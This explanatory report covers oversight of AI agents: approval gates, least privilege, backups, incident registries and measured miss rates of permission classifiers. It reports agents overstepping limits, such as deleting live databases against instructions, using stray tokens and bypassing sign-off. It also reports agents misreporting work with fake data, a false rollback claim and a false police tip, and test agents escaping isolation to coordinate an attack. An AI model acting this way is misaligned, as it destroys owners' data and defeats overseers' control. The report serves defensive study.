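AWS recommends enforcing the tiers at the gateway through which the agent reaches its tools. The agent can't bypass a rule there, as it might bypass an instruction in its prompt. Each request for approval should show the reviewer the proposed action, the agent's reasons, the likely impact and what the agent has done so far. If nobody answers in time, the request should go to a second reviewer or the system should fall back on a safe default. For a deletion, the safe default is to refuse, but the default for a payment due today is harder to choose because not paying may also do damage.

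At a minute each, the 80 approvals would take one person 80 minutes a day. At HSE's usual failure rate for operators, one in ten, about 15 irreversible errors a year would still get through. Even at its best rate, one in 100, one or two would. These rates are for people responding to alarms in a plant, so they are only a rough guide to how often people approving payments would miss an error, but a safety engineer still would not rely on approval alone.

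A limit on single actions also needs a limit on totals. The FAA warns that several failures, each minor or major, can combine into a catastrophic one. If an agent may pay up to 100 units without approval, it could make fifty payments of 99 units, totaling 4,950, without ever asking for approval. A daily cap of 500 units on unapproved payments would stop the agent after five such payments in a day.

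The view behind these tiers has wide support. Researchers, AI companies and government bodies met in Singapore in May 2026 and set out ten principles for managing agents. One is that humans should make decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. But the group also wants agents that have proved reliable to have more freedom and need fewer approvals.

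A strict safety engineer would let a firm drop approvals for routine edits after a clean year, but would resist dropping them for irreversible actions. An agent that gets 0.005% of its irreversible actions wrong has about a one in four chance of making no such error in a year. If the firm dropped the approvals after that clean year, it would have one or two severe errors on average in the next.

### Permissions and recovery

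Removing an agent's ability to take an action is more reliable than having it ask for approval. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent has only the access it needs for its current task and loses that access afterwards. For instance, an agent that prepares payments doesn't need the bank login. It can write a payment file, which a separate program sends once a person has approved it. The firm can also rule out some actions completely, such as the agent changing its own permissions or switching off its logs.

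Least privilege has to cover both files and the network. An agent that can't edit system files may still send confidential data to an outside address, and an agent with no network access may still delete everything in the folders it can reach.

A written instruction doesn't limit an agent's access. Rabanser and colleagues mention that a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it. The assistant could not have deleted the database with a login that lacked permission to do so.

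Some irreversible actions can be made reversible, which moves them to a milder class. With delayed deletion, the agent's delete command only hides a record, and a separate program that the agent can't control erases it later, for example after 30 days. Suppose 30 of the hypothetical agent's 80 irreversible actions are deletions. A wrong deletion could then be corrected at a loss of about 20 units, instead of causing a loss of 5,000. The expected loss from deletions would fall from 750 units a day to 3 without any review.

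The other 50 actions would still need approval. If reviewers miss one error in ten, those actions would cause a loss of 125 units a day. With both delayed deletion and approval, the loss from all 80 actions would be 128 units a day instead of 2,000.

Firms can also briefly delay some payments and messages. But a delay helps only if someone notices the error before the delay ends, and it does not help with a leak of confidential data. Keeping data longer also means holding personal data that the firm may be legally required to erase.

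Backups protect the firm when everything else has failed, so the agent must not be able to access them. If one login can delete both a database and its backup, a single mistake can destroy both, and by aviation's standard the firm has only one layer of protection. The firm can add a second layer by keeping the backup in a separate account, in storage that nobody can overwrite for a fixed period.

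A backup can also stop working without anyone noticing. Aviation engineers call such a fault a latent failure, and the FAA has a rule of thumb for significant ones that manufacturers can't eliminate:

failure rate × time the fault can stay hidden ≤ 1 in 1,000

Suppose a backup silently stops working once in 1,000 days on average. If the firm tests it once a month, the failure rate multiplied by the time between tests is 30/1,000, or 3%, which is 30 times the 0.1% limit. A daily automatic test that restores some of the data would just meet the limit. The FAA also prefers automatic monitoring to scheduled checks by people.

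Together these measures give an agent something like the nuclear industry's five levels of defence. Narrow permissions prevent errors, monitoring catches unusual behaviour, approval requirements let a person stop individual actions, and delayed deletion and backups limit the damage. The last level is a plan for responding to the errors that get through, including whom to call at the bank and how to warn customers.

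### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also sets stricter duties for some classes of AI, but it defines those classes by use. Although the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, its oversight duties apply to a list of high-risk uses rather than to systems above a calculated level of risk.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, override their output and stop them. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and context of use. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone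 acts on it.

The definition of risk has applied since February 2025. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A firm should check the date in force for its system before relying on these articles.

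Many agents fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk list. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts common agents by the duties their work triggers. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk. An accounting agent is high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness, but not just because it triggers payments, and coding agents are not high-risk by default. The Act's oversight duties may therefore apply to an agent that only ranks CVs but not to one that could pay every employee twice. A firm that complies with the Act still needs its own list of dangerous actions.

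### Agents without a fixed list of failures

Critics doubt that rules made for valves and aircraft can work for agents. An aircraft manufacturer starts by listing what each system does and how it could fail. An agent with a command line can write a new program for each task, so nobody can list everything it might do. The danger of an action also depends on its context, so a rule based only on the delete command will be too strict for some deletions or too lenient for others.

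Defenders reply that a firm can fix the agent's permissions and its own means of recovery even if it can't predict the agent's behaviour. It doesn't need to foresee every way an agent could decide to empty a bank account if the agent has no access to the account. The firm needs a list of the agent's logins, tools and connected systems, and that list is finite. Nannini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the law, arguing that a provider's main task is a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and of the people it affects. They also argue that providers should enforce limits on access outside the model.

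Aviation offers some precedent. The FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests for emergency exits and lighting, rather than failure probabilities, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate those probabilities. For complex systems that nobody can test exhaustively, it accepts disciplined development methods, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm.

The reply works best when the agent's access is narrow. An agent with a full command line, an open internet connection and an administrator's login has a short list of tools but can reach nearly everything the firm owns. Rules that block particular commands won't contain it, because it can get the same result with a different command. The firm has to restrict the login and the addresses the agent can contact, which will make the agent less useful for some tasks.

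Classifying actions too cautiously also causes problems. If the firm moved the 920 correctable outside actions into the approval tier, reviewers would have 1,000 requests a day, or nearly 17 hours of work. They would probably start approving requests without reading them, including the 80 that matter most.

Permissions also can't separate right actions from wrong ones of the same type. An agent allowed to pay suppliers can pay the wrong one, and an agent allowed to email customers can send them someone else's records. A firm can cap the size of each payment, limit the number of email recipients, and delay both payments and emails. But it still needs a person or a classifier to notice mistakes within those limits.

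## Where severe losses have come from in real incidents

Tail limits and fixed limits both work best if severe harm comes from a few kinds of action that a firm can identify in advance, because a small number of reviews can then cover most of the danger. If severe harm can come from almost any action, reviewing the hypothetical agent's 80 irreversible actions a day would miss much of it. Usage data and incident records allow a partial test of how concentrated severe harm is.

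### How common irreversible actions are

The figure of 0.8% for irreversible actions comes from a study Anthropic published in February 2026. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the connection through which other companies' software uses its models. Claude read each call in context, including the conversation so far. It rated the call's risk from 1 to 10 and judged whether a person took part and whether anyone could undo the action. About 8,000 calls appeared irreversible. Of all the calls sampled, about 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

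The 73% is an upper bound because Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Anthropic checked Claude's labels by hand and found that it was nearly always right when it reported no involvement. A transcript can contain a person's words without anyone supervising the agent, such as when the agent is moderating users' messages. Human involvement was lower for harder work, at 67% of calls on complex tasks and 87% on the simplest ones.

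The 0.8% is a share of sampled calls, so it gives the most weight to agents that take many small steps, such as file edits. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, so the share could be much higher in an office that uses agents to answer customers. The 0.8% could also be too high, because Claude could not distinguish real actions from simulated ones, and some of the calls that looked most dangerous were probably security tests.

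Retrieving patients' medical records only reads data, but it was among the groups of calls with the highest average risk, at 4.4. A rule that covered only permanent changes would allow it.

Some later figures measure misbehaviour instead of irreversibility. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report for its Mythos Preview model, gives rates from Anthropic's monitoring. The model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses and transferred data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%. At a million responses a day, those rates would allow up to 100 cases of getting around restrictions and two unauthorised data transfers each day. The rates don't measure how much harm these cases caused.

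### What the incident collections contain

Several groups have collected public reports of agent failures. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged duplicates to get 487 records, each with a link and a supporting quotation. They count harm as real only if somebody suffered it, so a demonstrated attack on a live product doesn't qualify by itself.

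| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Security flaw disclosed to the vendor or public | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The 92 failures without an attacker are the most relevant to everyday oversight, but a generative AI system took the action itself in only 38 of them. Of those 38, 34 did real harm. Most of the others involve physical machines that run without generative AI. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives the company an interest in how the registry presents the danger.

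*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) presents ROGUE-AI, a collection of incidents involving AI agents. AI models searched the web for reports and compared each one with the most detailed source they could open, which led the researchers to correct 76 of 253 records. Of the 199 incidents that met their criteria, 72 caused real-world harm. The most common harm was data loss (32 cases), followed by data disclosure and escapes from restricted environments (10 each).

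Attackers played no part in 62 of the 72 incidents. Only two of the 72 involved prompt injection, compared with 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated. A firm that chose its safeguards based on published attacks would therefore prepare for problems quite different from those that have usually occurred.

The causes give some support for fixed limits. In 21 of the 72 cases, an agent took a high-impact action for which a human process would normally require confirmation, a limit or narrower access. In another 23, the agent took an ordinary action on the wrong target, such as the wrong database or recipient. A gate on deletions or payments might still cover many of these, but the reviewer would have to notice the wrong target.

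Limiting a short list of commands works less well for protecting files. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports about 13 coding agents, mostly from the issue pages where developers report software problems. They analysed the effects described in the 207 reports with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Where a report showed whether the data could be recovered, 40% of cases involved data that was at least partly unrecoverable (23% total losses and 17% partial). Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair.

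Agents overwrote or corrupted files in 44% of the cases, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. Overwriting a file is an edit, which the hypothetical firm treats as routine. Claude Code's exemption for edits inside the project folder works only if the developer has saved an earlier version, and some of the partial losses in the study were of work that nobody had yet saved that way. About 42% of the reports involved harm outside the project, where narrower file access would have helped.

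### Why these counts don't give a failure rate

These collections can't be used to calculate a failure rate because successful runs don't generate incident reports and so aren't counted. People also rarely report failures that do no harm, which is probably why 87 of the registry's 92 failures without an attacker (95%) did real harm. That percentage therefore can't be applied to agent failures in general.

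Which incidents get published also depends on who looks for them. One independent research site supplied the largest group of records in the registry. Among records in which a generative AI system acted, 24% involved real harm, but the share rises to 31% without that site and to 40% without the ten largest sources. The registry also doesn't weight events by size, so an attack on thousands of people and the loss of one database can each count as a single record.

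Searches can miss even published incidents. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 695 incidents from two public repositories for *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. They then checked a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records their searches had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the searches missed nearly 230 incidents in total, not counting those that never reached either repository.

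The incident counts also don't show whether incidents are becoming more common per task. ROGUE-AI has 13 incidents without an attacker from 2025 and 77 from the first ten months of 2026. The rate per task fell if people used agents ten times as much in 2026, but if use only doubled, the rate rose unless people had become more willing to report problems.

Adding up all losses and calculating the share from each class of action would test the assumption behind tail limits most directly. The collections don't have the data for this either. Kumar and colleagues found too little information about reversibility or financial loss to analyse, and for 390 of their 487 records it is unclear from the sources whether any safeguard worked.

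Companies can estimate incident rates better from their own records, because they know how many runs were uneventful. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Some of its models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real systems because a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. A rate from that review would have a proper denominator, but it would describe models in hacking tests and be little use for judging an agent that files invoices.

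### Three deleted databases

Individual cases give more detail about the action that did the damage. The three best-known deletions happened within ten months of each other.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Nobody reviewed the commands before they ran. The agent then reported that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

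In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost the database of DataTalks.Club, a platform for online courses. He was moving a different website to Amazon's cloud with Claude Code and Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems. Terraform keeps a state file, a record of what it manages. Grigorev gives the sequence in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*:

1. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added the new site to the course platform's existing setup. The agent had advised him to keep them separate.
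2. He had left the state file on his old computer, so Terraform started to create a second copy of everything. He saw the long list of new resources and stopped it.
3. He asked the agent to delete only the duplicates, then gave it an archive from the old computer so it could compare the two.
4. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform.
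5. The agent announced that it would run "terraform destroy" because this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one by one. That seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it run.

The command deleted the whole platform, including two and a half years of homework and projects, along with the automated backups. Amazon's support staff found a backup that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

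In April 2026, an AI agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, deleted the company's live database while doing routine work in a test environment. PocketOS founder Jer Crane reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, found that its login details didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one delete request to the hosting provider, Railway. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete data. The database was gone in nine seconds, and the backups appeared to be gone too. Neither the agent's software nor Railway required anyone to confirm the deletion.

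Crane first restored a three-month-old copy, and his customers spent a Saturday reconstructing bookings. Railway later recovered the full database, two days after the deletion according to Mallett (2026) in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*. Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that, according to the company, Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site and the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable.

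| | Replit | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Building an application, during a code freeze | Moving another website to the cloud | Routine work in a test environment |
| Fatal action | Commands that deleted the live database | "terraform destroy" with the wrong state file | One request to delete a storage volume |
| Human review | None | The owner read the agent's plan and let it run | None |
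| What restored the data | The platform's rollback | A backup that Amazon's staff found | The provider's disaster backups |

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) point out in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* that in all three cases the agent's instructions failed to stop it, and the data survived in a layer the agent couldn't reach. None of the owners knew for certain that they could recover the data from that layer. If any of the three restorations had failed, the same mistake would have done far more damage, so the severity of these incidents depended partly on luck.

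An average error rate would have helped somewhat in the Replit case. The day before Lemkin reported the deletion, he complained that the agent was covering up faults with fake data and fake reports (The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database*, 2025). Those failures might have used up a team's error budget that day and led the team to cut the agent off. This supports the argument that frequent small failures can warn of large ones.

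There was no such warning in the other two cases. At DataTalks.Club, most of the agent's steps looked reasonable individually, and it had given good advice that Grigorev ignored. If the PocketOS agent had taken 5,000 actions that month and got 145 of them wrong, the deletion would have raised its error rate from 2.90% to 2.92%.

A gate on deletions of live data would, at least in principle, have covered the damaging action in all three cases. At Replit, the freeze existed only as an instruction to the agent, which had working access to the live database throughout. At PocketOS, the dashboard of the provider, Railway, already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the agent used an older route that deleted at once. Railway has since added the same delay to that route. A limit has to cover every route to the data, including those that people in the firm have forgotten.

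At DataTalks.Club, Grigorev was watching and could have refused. A prompt asking him to approve "terraform destroy" would probably have changed nothing, because he believed the command would delete only duplicates. A list of what it was about to delete, including the live database, would have given him a much better chance of catching the mistake. He now reviews every plan himself and runs every destructive command by hand. He also has a backup restored automatically each night to check that it works.

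An agent can also have enough access to bypass an approval requirement. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe how Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug in 2025. Amazon had correctly classified changes to the live system as needing sign-off from two people, but the agent's permissions let it bypass that rule, and it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

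### Unintended actions on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. Some of the websites were run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal.

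In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The police system marked it as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

Agents that browse the internet routinely fill in web forms. Among thousands of submitted forms, the false murder tip would hardly have changed an average error rate, and a grader who saw only that the form went through might have counted it as a success. But a plausible tip that named a real person could have done serious harm. A rule requiring a person to approve any message to an outside organisation would have covered the submission, even if no one had predicted a false murder tip. Anthropic set a stricter limit by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

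In a July 2026 test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. Requiring approval for outside messages would also have covered these actions, although the test deliberately left internet access open and some safeguards off. An average over test runs would have counted the attack as one failure, regardless of how many people might have installed the malicious code.

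Anthropic has also added a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. If the classifier detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Harm from ordinary-looking steps

In some incidents, severe harm came from actions that didn't look dangerous. The Replit deletion may be one of them. Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt it as a small software project in which the tests used the same database as the live site. The agent's task was to fix a broken search page during a code freeze. A developer would normally run the tests after a fix, but here the tests erased 1,206 live records. Current models erased the records this way in about half of the runs. When the researchers gave the tests a temporary database instead, the live records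 survived all 15 runs.

Wang, Alam and colleagues had no access to Replit's logs, so this shows how such a loss can happen but doesn't establish which command the original agent ran. The possibility is still a problem for any approval gate that sorts actions by name. Running tests is among the most routine things a coding agent does, so a firm that required approval for it would get requests all day.

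The rebuilt case also shows how an average can look excellent while one team is in serious danger. Suppose one project in 1,000 has this fault, and an agent that runs the tests there erases the database half the time. Across all projects, the agent erases a database in only 0.05% of test runs. Neither the firm's overall error rate nor the type of command reveals the danger, because it depends on the project. A separate login that can't change live data would protect the affected team whatever the agent runs.

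Across 108 reconstructed incidents, five models repeated the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% of runs without the suspected cause. The researchers later tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 63 of the incidents. It did harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the other models on the same incidents. The five models did no harm where the researchers tested a confirmation step. However, the simulated user approved only actions that the task had asked for, and Grigorev's case suggests that real users are less reliable.

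Harm can also build up from many small actions. In another ROGUE-AI case, a user told an assistant running on the agent software OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete but not delete any. When the agent shortened its record of the conversation to save space, it lost that instruction and deleted more than 200 emails. Deleting one email is a minor error, so a limit on severe single actions would have allowed each deletion. A cap of, say, 20 deletions an hour would have stopped the agent early. A check built into the software, rather than an instruction in the conversation, would have stopped it at the first email.

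The largest case so far occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in cybersecurity tests, each in an environment meant to be isolated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, read the agents' messages, and Wang, Alam and colleagues summarise its findings. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat through a shared software store, where they found agents from other test environments. One agent opened a message board and asked for help. About 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack reached internal data and login credentials.

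A reviewer reading the first request for help would probably not have classed it as severe, and most of the messages would have counted as harmless in an overall average. But the later steps included breaking into another company's systems, which belongs on any list of dangerous actions and which a reliable block on outside connections would have prevented. The case therefore supports strict limits on what agents can reach, but not reviewing only the actions that look severe.

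Wang, Alam and colleagues reproduced the start of this incident with 70 agents, half of which lacked a key they needed. When a configuration file listed a message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for one. When it listed a read-only site instead, none of the 70 agents posted. In a larger run with an explicit rule against messaging other agents, 39 of 50 agents without a key still posted. No agent passed a key to another in the experiment, so it doesn't show how requests for help turn into an attack.

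Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, offers a simple model of how such risks grow. At each attempt, the agent may finish the task, stop safely, do something outside its limits, or carry on. If the chances stay the same from one attempt to the next:

chance of going outside the limits within K attempts = (e / h) × (1 − (1 − h)^K)

Suppose that on each attempt an agent has a 1% chance of succeeding at something outside its limits and a 1% chance of finishing properly, and that either one ends the run. Its chance of overstepping is about 9% within 10 attempts and 43% within 100. If it also has an 8% chance per attempt of stopping to ask for help, its chance of overstepping never exceeds 10%, however long it runs.

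A 1% error rate per attempt would meet many average targets, but an agent that keeps trying could have a nearly even chance of breaking its limits at least once. A firm can reduce that risk by capping the number of attempts, even if it can't tell which attempt will do the damage. Impossible tasks deserve particular attention because the agent can't end the run by succeeding. Bouke calculates from developers' figures that unauthorised coordination between agents was about 47 times as common on tasks that agents never solved as on tasks they solved.

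Bouke also separates e into the chance that the agent tries something outside its limits and the chance that its environment lets the attempt succeed. In a review of 22 incidents, 13 agents carried on when they should have stopped, and the environment allowed the action in 20. The second figure probably overstates how often environments fail, because few companies publish a report when a safeguard works.

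## Whether severe actions can be recognised before they run

Every approach except the plain average requires identifying severe actions, ideally before they happen. The incident records suggest this is hard, because some of the worst losses began with ordinary steps, such as running a project's tests. Several groups have measured how well software can recognise dangerous actions in advance.

### How Anthropic's classifier sorts actions

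The classifier in Claude Code has some of the most detailed published error rates. When Anthropic described it in March 2026, Claude Code sorted actions into three tiers: calls to tools that can't change anything, edits inside the project folder, and everything else. Only the third tier went to the classifier.

Users of Claude Code can also approve kinds of action in advance. Many developers had allowed every shell command or every Python program, which would have kept the riskiest commands from reaching the classifier. Auto mode suspends these broad approvals and keeps narrow ones, although Anthropic warns that any list of broad approvals "will inevitably be incomplete".

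The classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model, with written instructions. The instructions included more than twenty rules against actions such as destroying or leaking data, switching off logs, running untrusted code, and changing shared systems. A few exceptions allowed routine work, such as installing software that the project already listed. The classifier had two stages, a fast filter that gave only a yes or no and a slower check that read the same material again.

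A blocked agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to stop and ask the user.

### Fewer interruptions and more misses

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. It also used 52 real actions that it calls overeager, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user wanted.

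| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also more than doubled the miss rate on the real cases and tripled it on the synthetic leaks. The 17% miss rate is more relevant to everyday work, though it is rough because it comes from only 52 cases.

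Anthropic accepted this trade so that agents could work without constant interruptions. An agent would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions on average with the fast filter alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages. A classifier that developers leave on may well prevent more harm than a stricter one they turn off. In a later Anthropic trial, the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than human reviewers did.

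But using the same two stages for every action gives up detection where it is most valuable. Suppose the classifier checks the hypothetical agent's 80 irreversible actions a day, of which 0.5% are wrong, and has the same error rates on them as in Anthropic's tests of ordinary and overeager actions:

| | False alarms per day | Expected loss per day from misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 6.8 | 132 |
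| Both stages | 0.3 | 340 |

For irreversible actions, the second stage prevents about 6.5 false alarms a day but adds 208 units of expected loss. It would be worth using on them only if each false alarm caused a loss of more than 32 units, and a minute of a reviewer's time is a far smaller loss than that. The fast filter would probably raise more false alarms on payments than on ordinary coding commands. But even if it blocked half of the harmless irreversible actions, the second stage would be worth using only if each false alarm caused a loss of more than about 5 units. This firm should therefore send any irreversible action that the fast filter flags directly to a person, and use the second stage for everything else.

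### Recognising danger and recognising permission

Anthropic examined the misses and found that the classifier had usually detected the dangerous action, such as a deletion or a change to shared infrastructure, but had wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. In others, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

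*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Code's auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%) when given deliberately ambiguous requests. The workload was very different from Anthropic's.

Much of the problem comes from requests that don't make clear what the agent is authorised to do. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code on the same 128 tasks that Ji and colleagues had used. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but it also tries to delete a colleague's.

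The three products' checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the answer key. For 132 of those 143 actions, the rule the agent broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned, so a checker could only have guessed. Replacing the checker's model with a stronger one from the same company didn't help for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, it reduced misses only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict, which counts as a block, and false alarms rose sharply as a result.

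Yang and colleagues then added a statement of what each request allowed, such as "only files in the test area that belong to this user and this project", and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
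| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which tuning a classifier's threshold can't achieve. The three agents also behaved better with the scope stated. They repeated all 128 tasks and proposed no actions outside it. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) found a similar effect in *Overeager Coding Agents* when they removed the statement of what the user had authorised. The rate at which Claude Code overstepped rose from 0.0% to 17.1% on otherwise identical tasks.

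Yang and colleagues wrote the scope statements from the answer key, so these results are close to the best that stating the scope could achieve. A busy user would leave things out, and the researchers didn't test incomplete or mistaken statements.

Some errors remained even with a complete statement. Codex rates how clearly the user authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run, it gave 76 of the 84 forbidden actions a low authorisation rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually on the grounds that the action was small or reversible. A firm that cares only about the worst outcomes might accept those approvals, though the colleague whose files disappeared probably wouldn't.

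Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether checkers can apply permissions when they have all the evidence in *Same Operation, Different Permission*. The tests kept each operation identical and changed only the evidence. For example, a refund was allowed while an employee had authority to issue it and forbidden after a manager had withdrawn that authority. Two of the eight checkers were right in all 160 cases. A filter trained to detect harmful content did worst, allowing 72 of the 80 forbidden operations, because operations such as refunds do not look harmful.

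The study also shows that a low miss rate doesn't prove that a checker recognises forbidden operations. In one run, a small model that had to explain its decision in a set format let no forbidden operation through, but it allowed only 10 of the 80 legitimate ones. Most of its blocks were answers that the software couldn't read, which counted as refusals. Adding a second checker can also reduce misses while blocking more legitimate requests. In a larger test with 1,215 access requests, the best model wrongly approved only one. Requiring a second model to agree removed that error but led to the rejection of 171 more legitimate requests.

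### Changes since March 2026

Anthropic has since made the classifier stricter about what counts as permission and given it more information. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would not send code or secrets to an outside destination, even with the user's approval. To do that, users must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The classifier also receives information about whether the destination of a code upload is public and, before a command that would discard unsaved work, whether the folder contains any.

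Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks before and after these changes, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of the ones the old version missed, and missed about 2% of the ones the old version caught. Apollo designed these attacks to defeat the classifier, so the 7% isn't comparable with the 17% for real overeager actions. The August announcement includes no new figure for the 52 real cases.

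By late November, Anthropic's documentation listed about 45 kinds of action that the classifier blocks by default. One is "terraform destroy", the command that deleted the DataTalks.Club platform. The classifier, which now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, also blocks forced deletion of a whole folder if it can't determine from the conversation which folder the command would delete.

An approval now has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, a user who approves a force-push must also name the branch. Each approval normally covers one action. The rule addresses the misses that Anthropic found in March, but it requires users to be more precise.

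According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the classifier at first trusts only the current project and its usual code servers, and treats any machine with "prod" in its name as sensitive. An administrator can also list the firm's trusted storage and live systems, so the classifier can treat the same upload as routine at one firm and as a leak at another. If the administrator forgets to list a live database with an unusual name, the classifier may treat it as unimportant.

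Anthropic still says that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### The same mistakes in different databases

A classifier that interpreted every request correctly would still need information about how much damage a mistake could do. Kaya and colleagues studied this with databases, in an experiment whose hypotheses they registered in advance.

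The first part of the study involved no AI. The researchers wrote 22 mistakes, such as deleting a table or overwriting every row, and had a script make them in four databases. They marked one row in 50 as protected and, after trying to restore the protected rows, checked whether any were still missing or altered.

| Database | Mistakes that caused permanent loss without a backup | Mistakes that caused it with a minimum backup |
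|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 17 of 21 | None |
| MySQL | 18 of 21 | None |
| MariaDB | 18 of 21 | None |
| SQLite | 15 of 17 | None |

Restoring the minimum backup, made by following each vendor's instructions, undid every loss of protected rows. The conditions were favourable, because the researchers made the backup just before the mistakes, with no work in between for a restore to erase. In MySQL and MariaDB, a restore did not remove an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created.

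Only one mistake was harmless in some databases and destructive in others. The script started a transaction (a group of changes that a user can cancel together), deleted a table and then cancelled the transaction. PostgreSQL and SQLite brought the table back, but MySQL and MariaDB had already made the deletion permanent.

Kaya and colleagues also compared a list of forbidden command patterns with a restricted login. Both stopped every attempt to delete a table. The list stopped half of the mass deletions of rows, and the login stopped a quarter. Neither stopped the script when it mistakenly ran a cleanup meant for test data on the live data, because this was an ordinary deletion that the login allowed. The list probably did better here than it would elsewhere, since the same people wrote the list and the mistakes at the same time.

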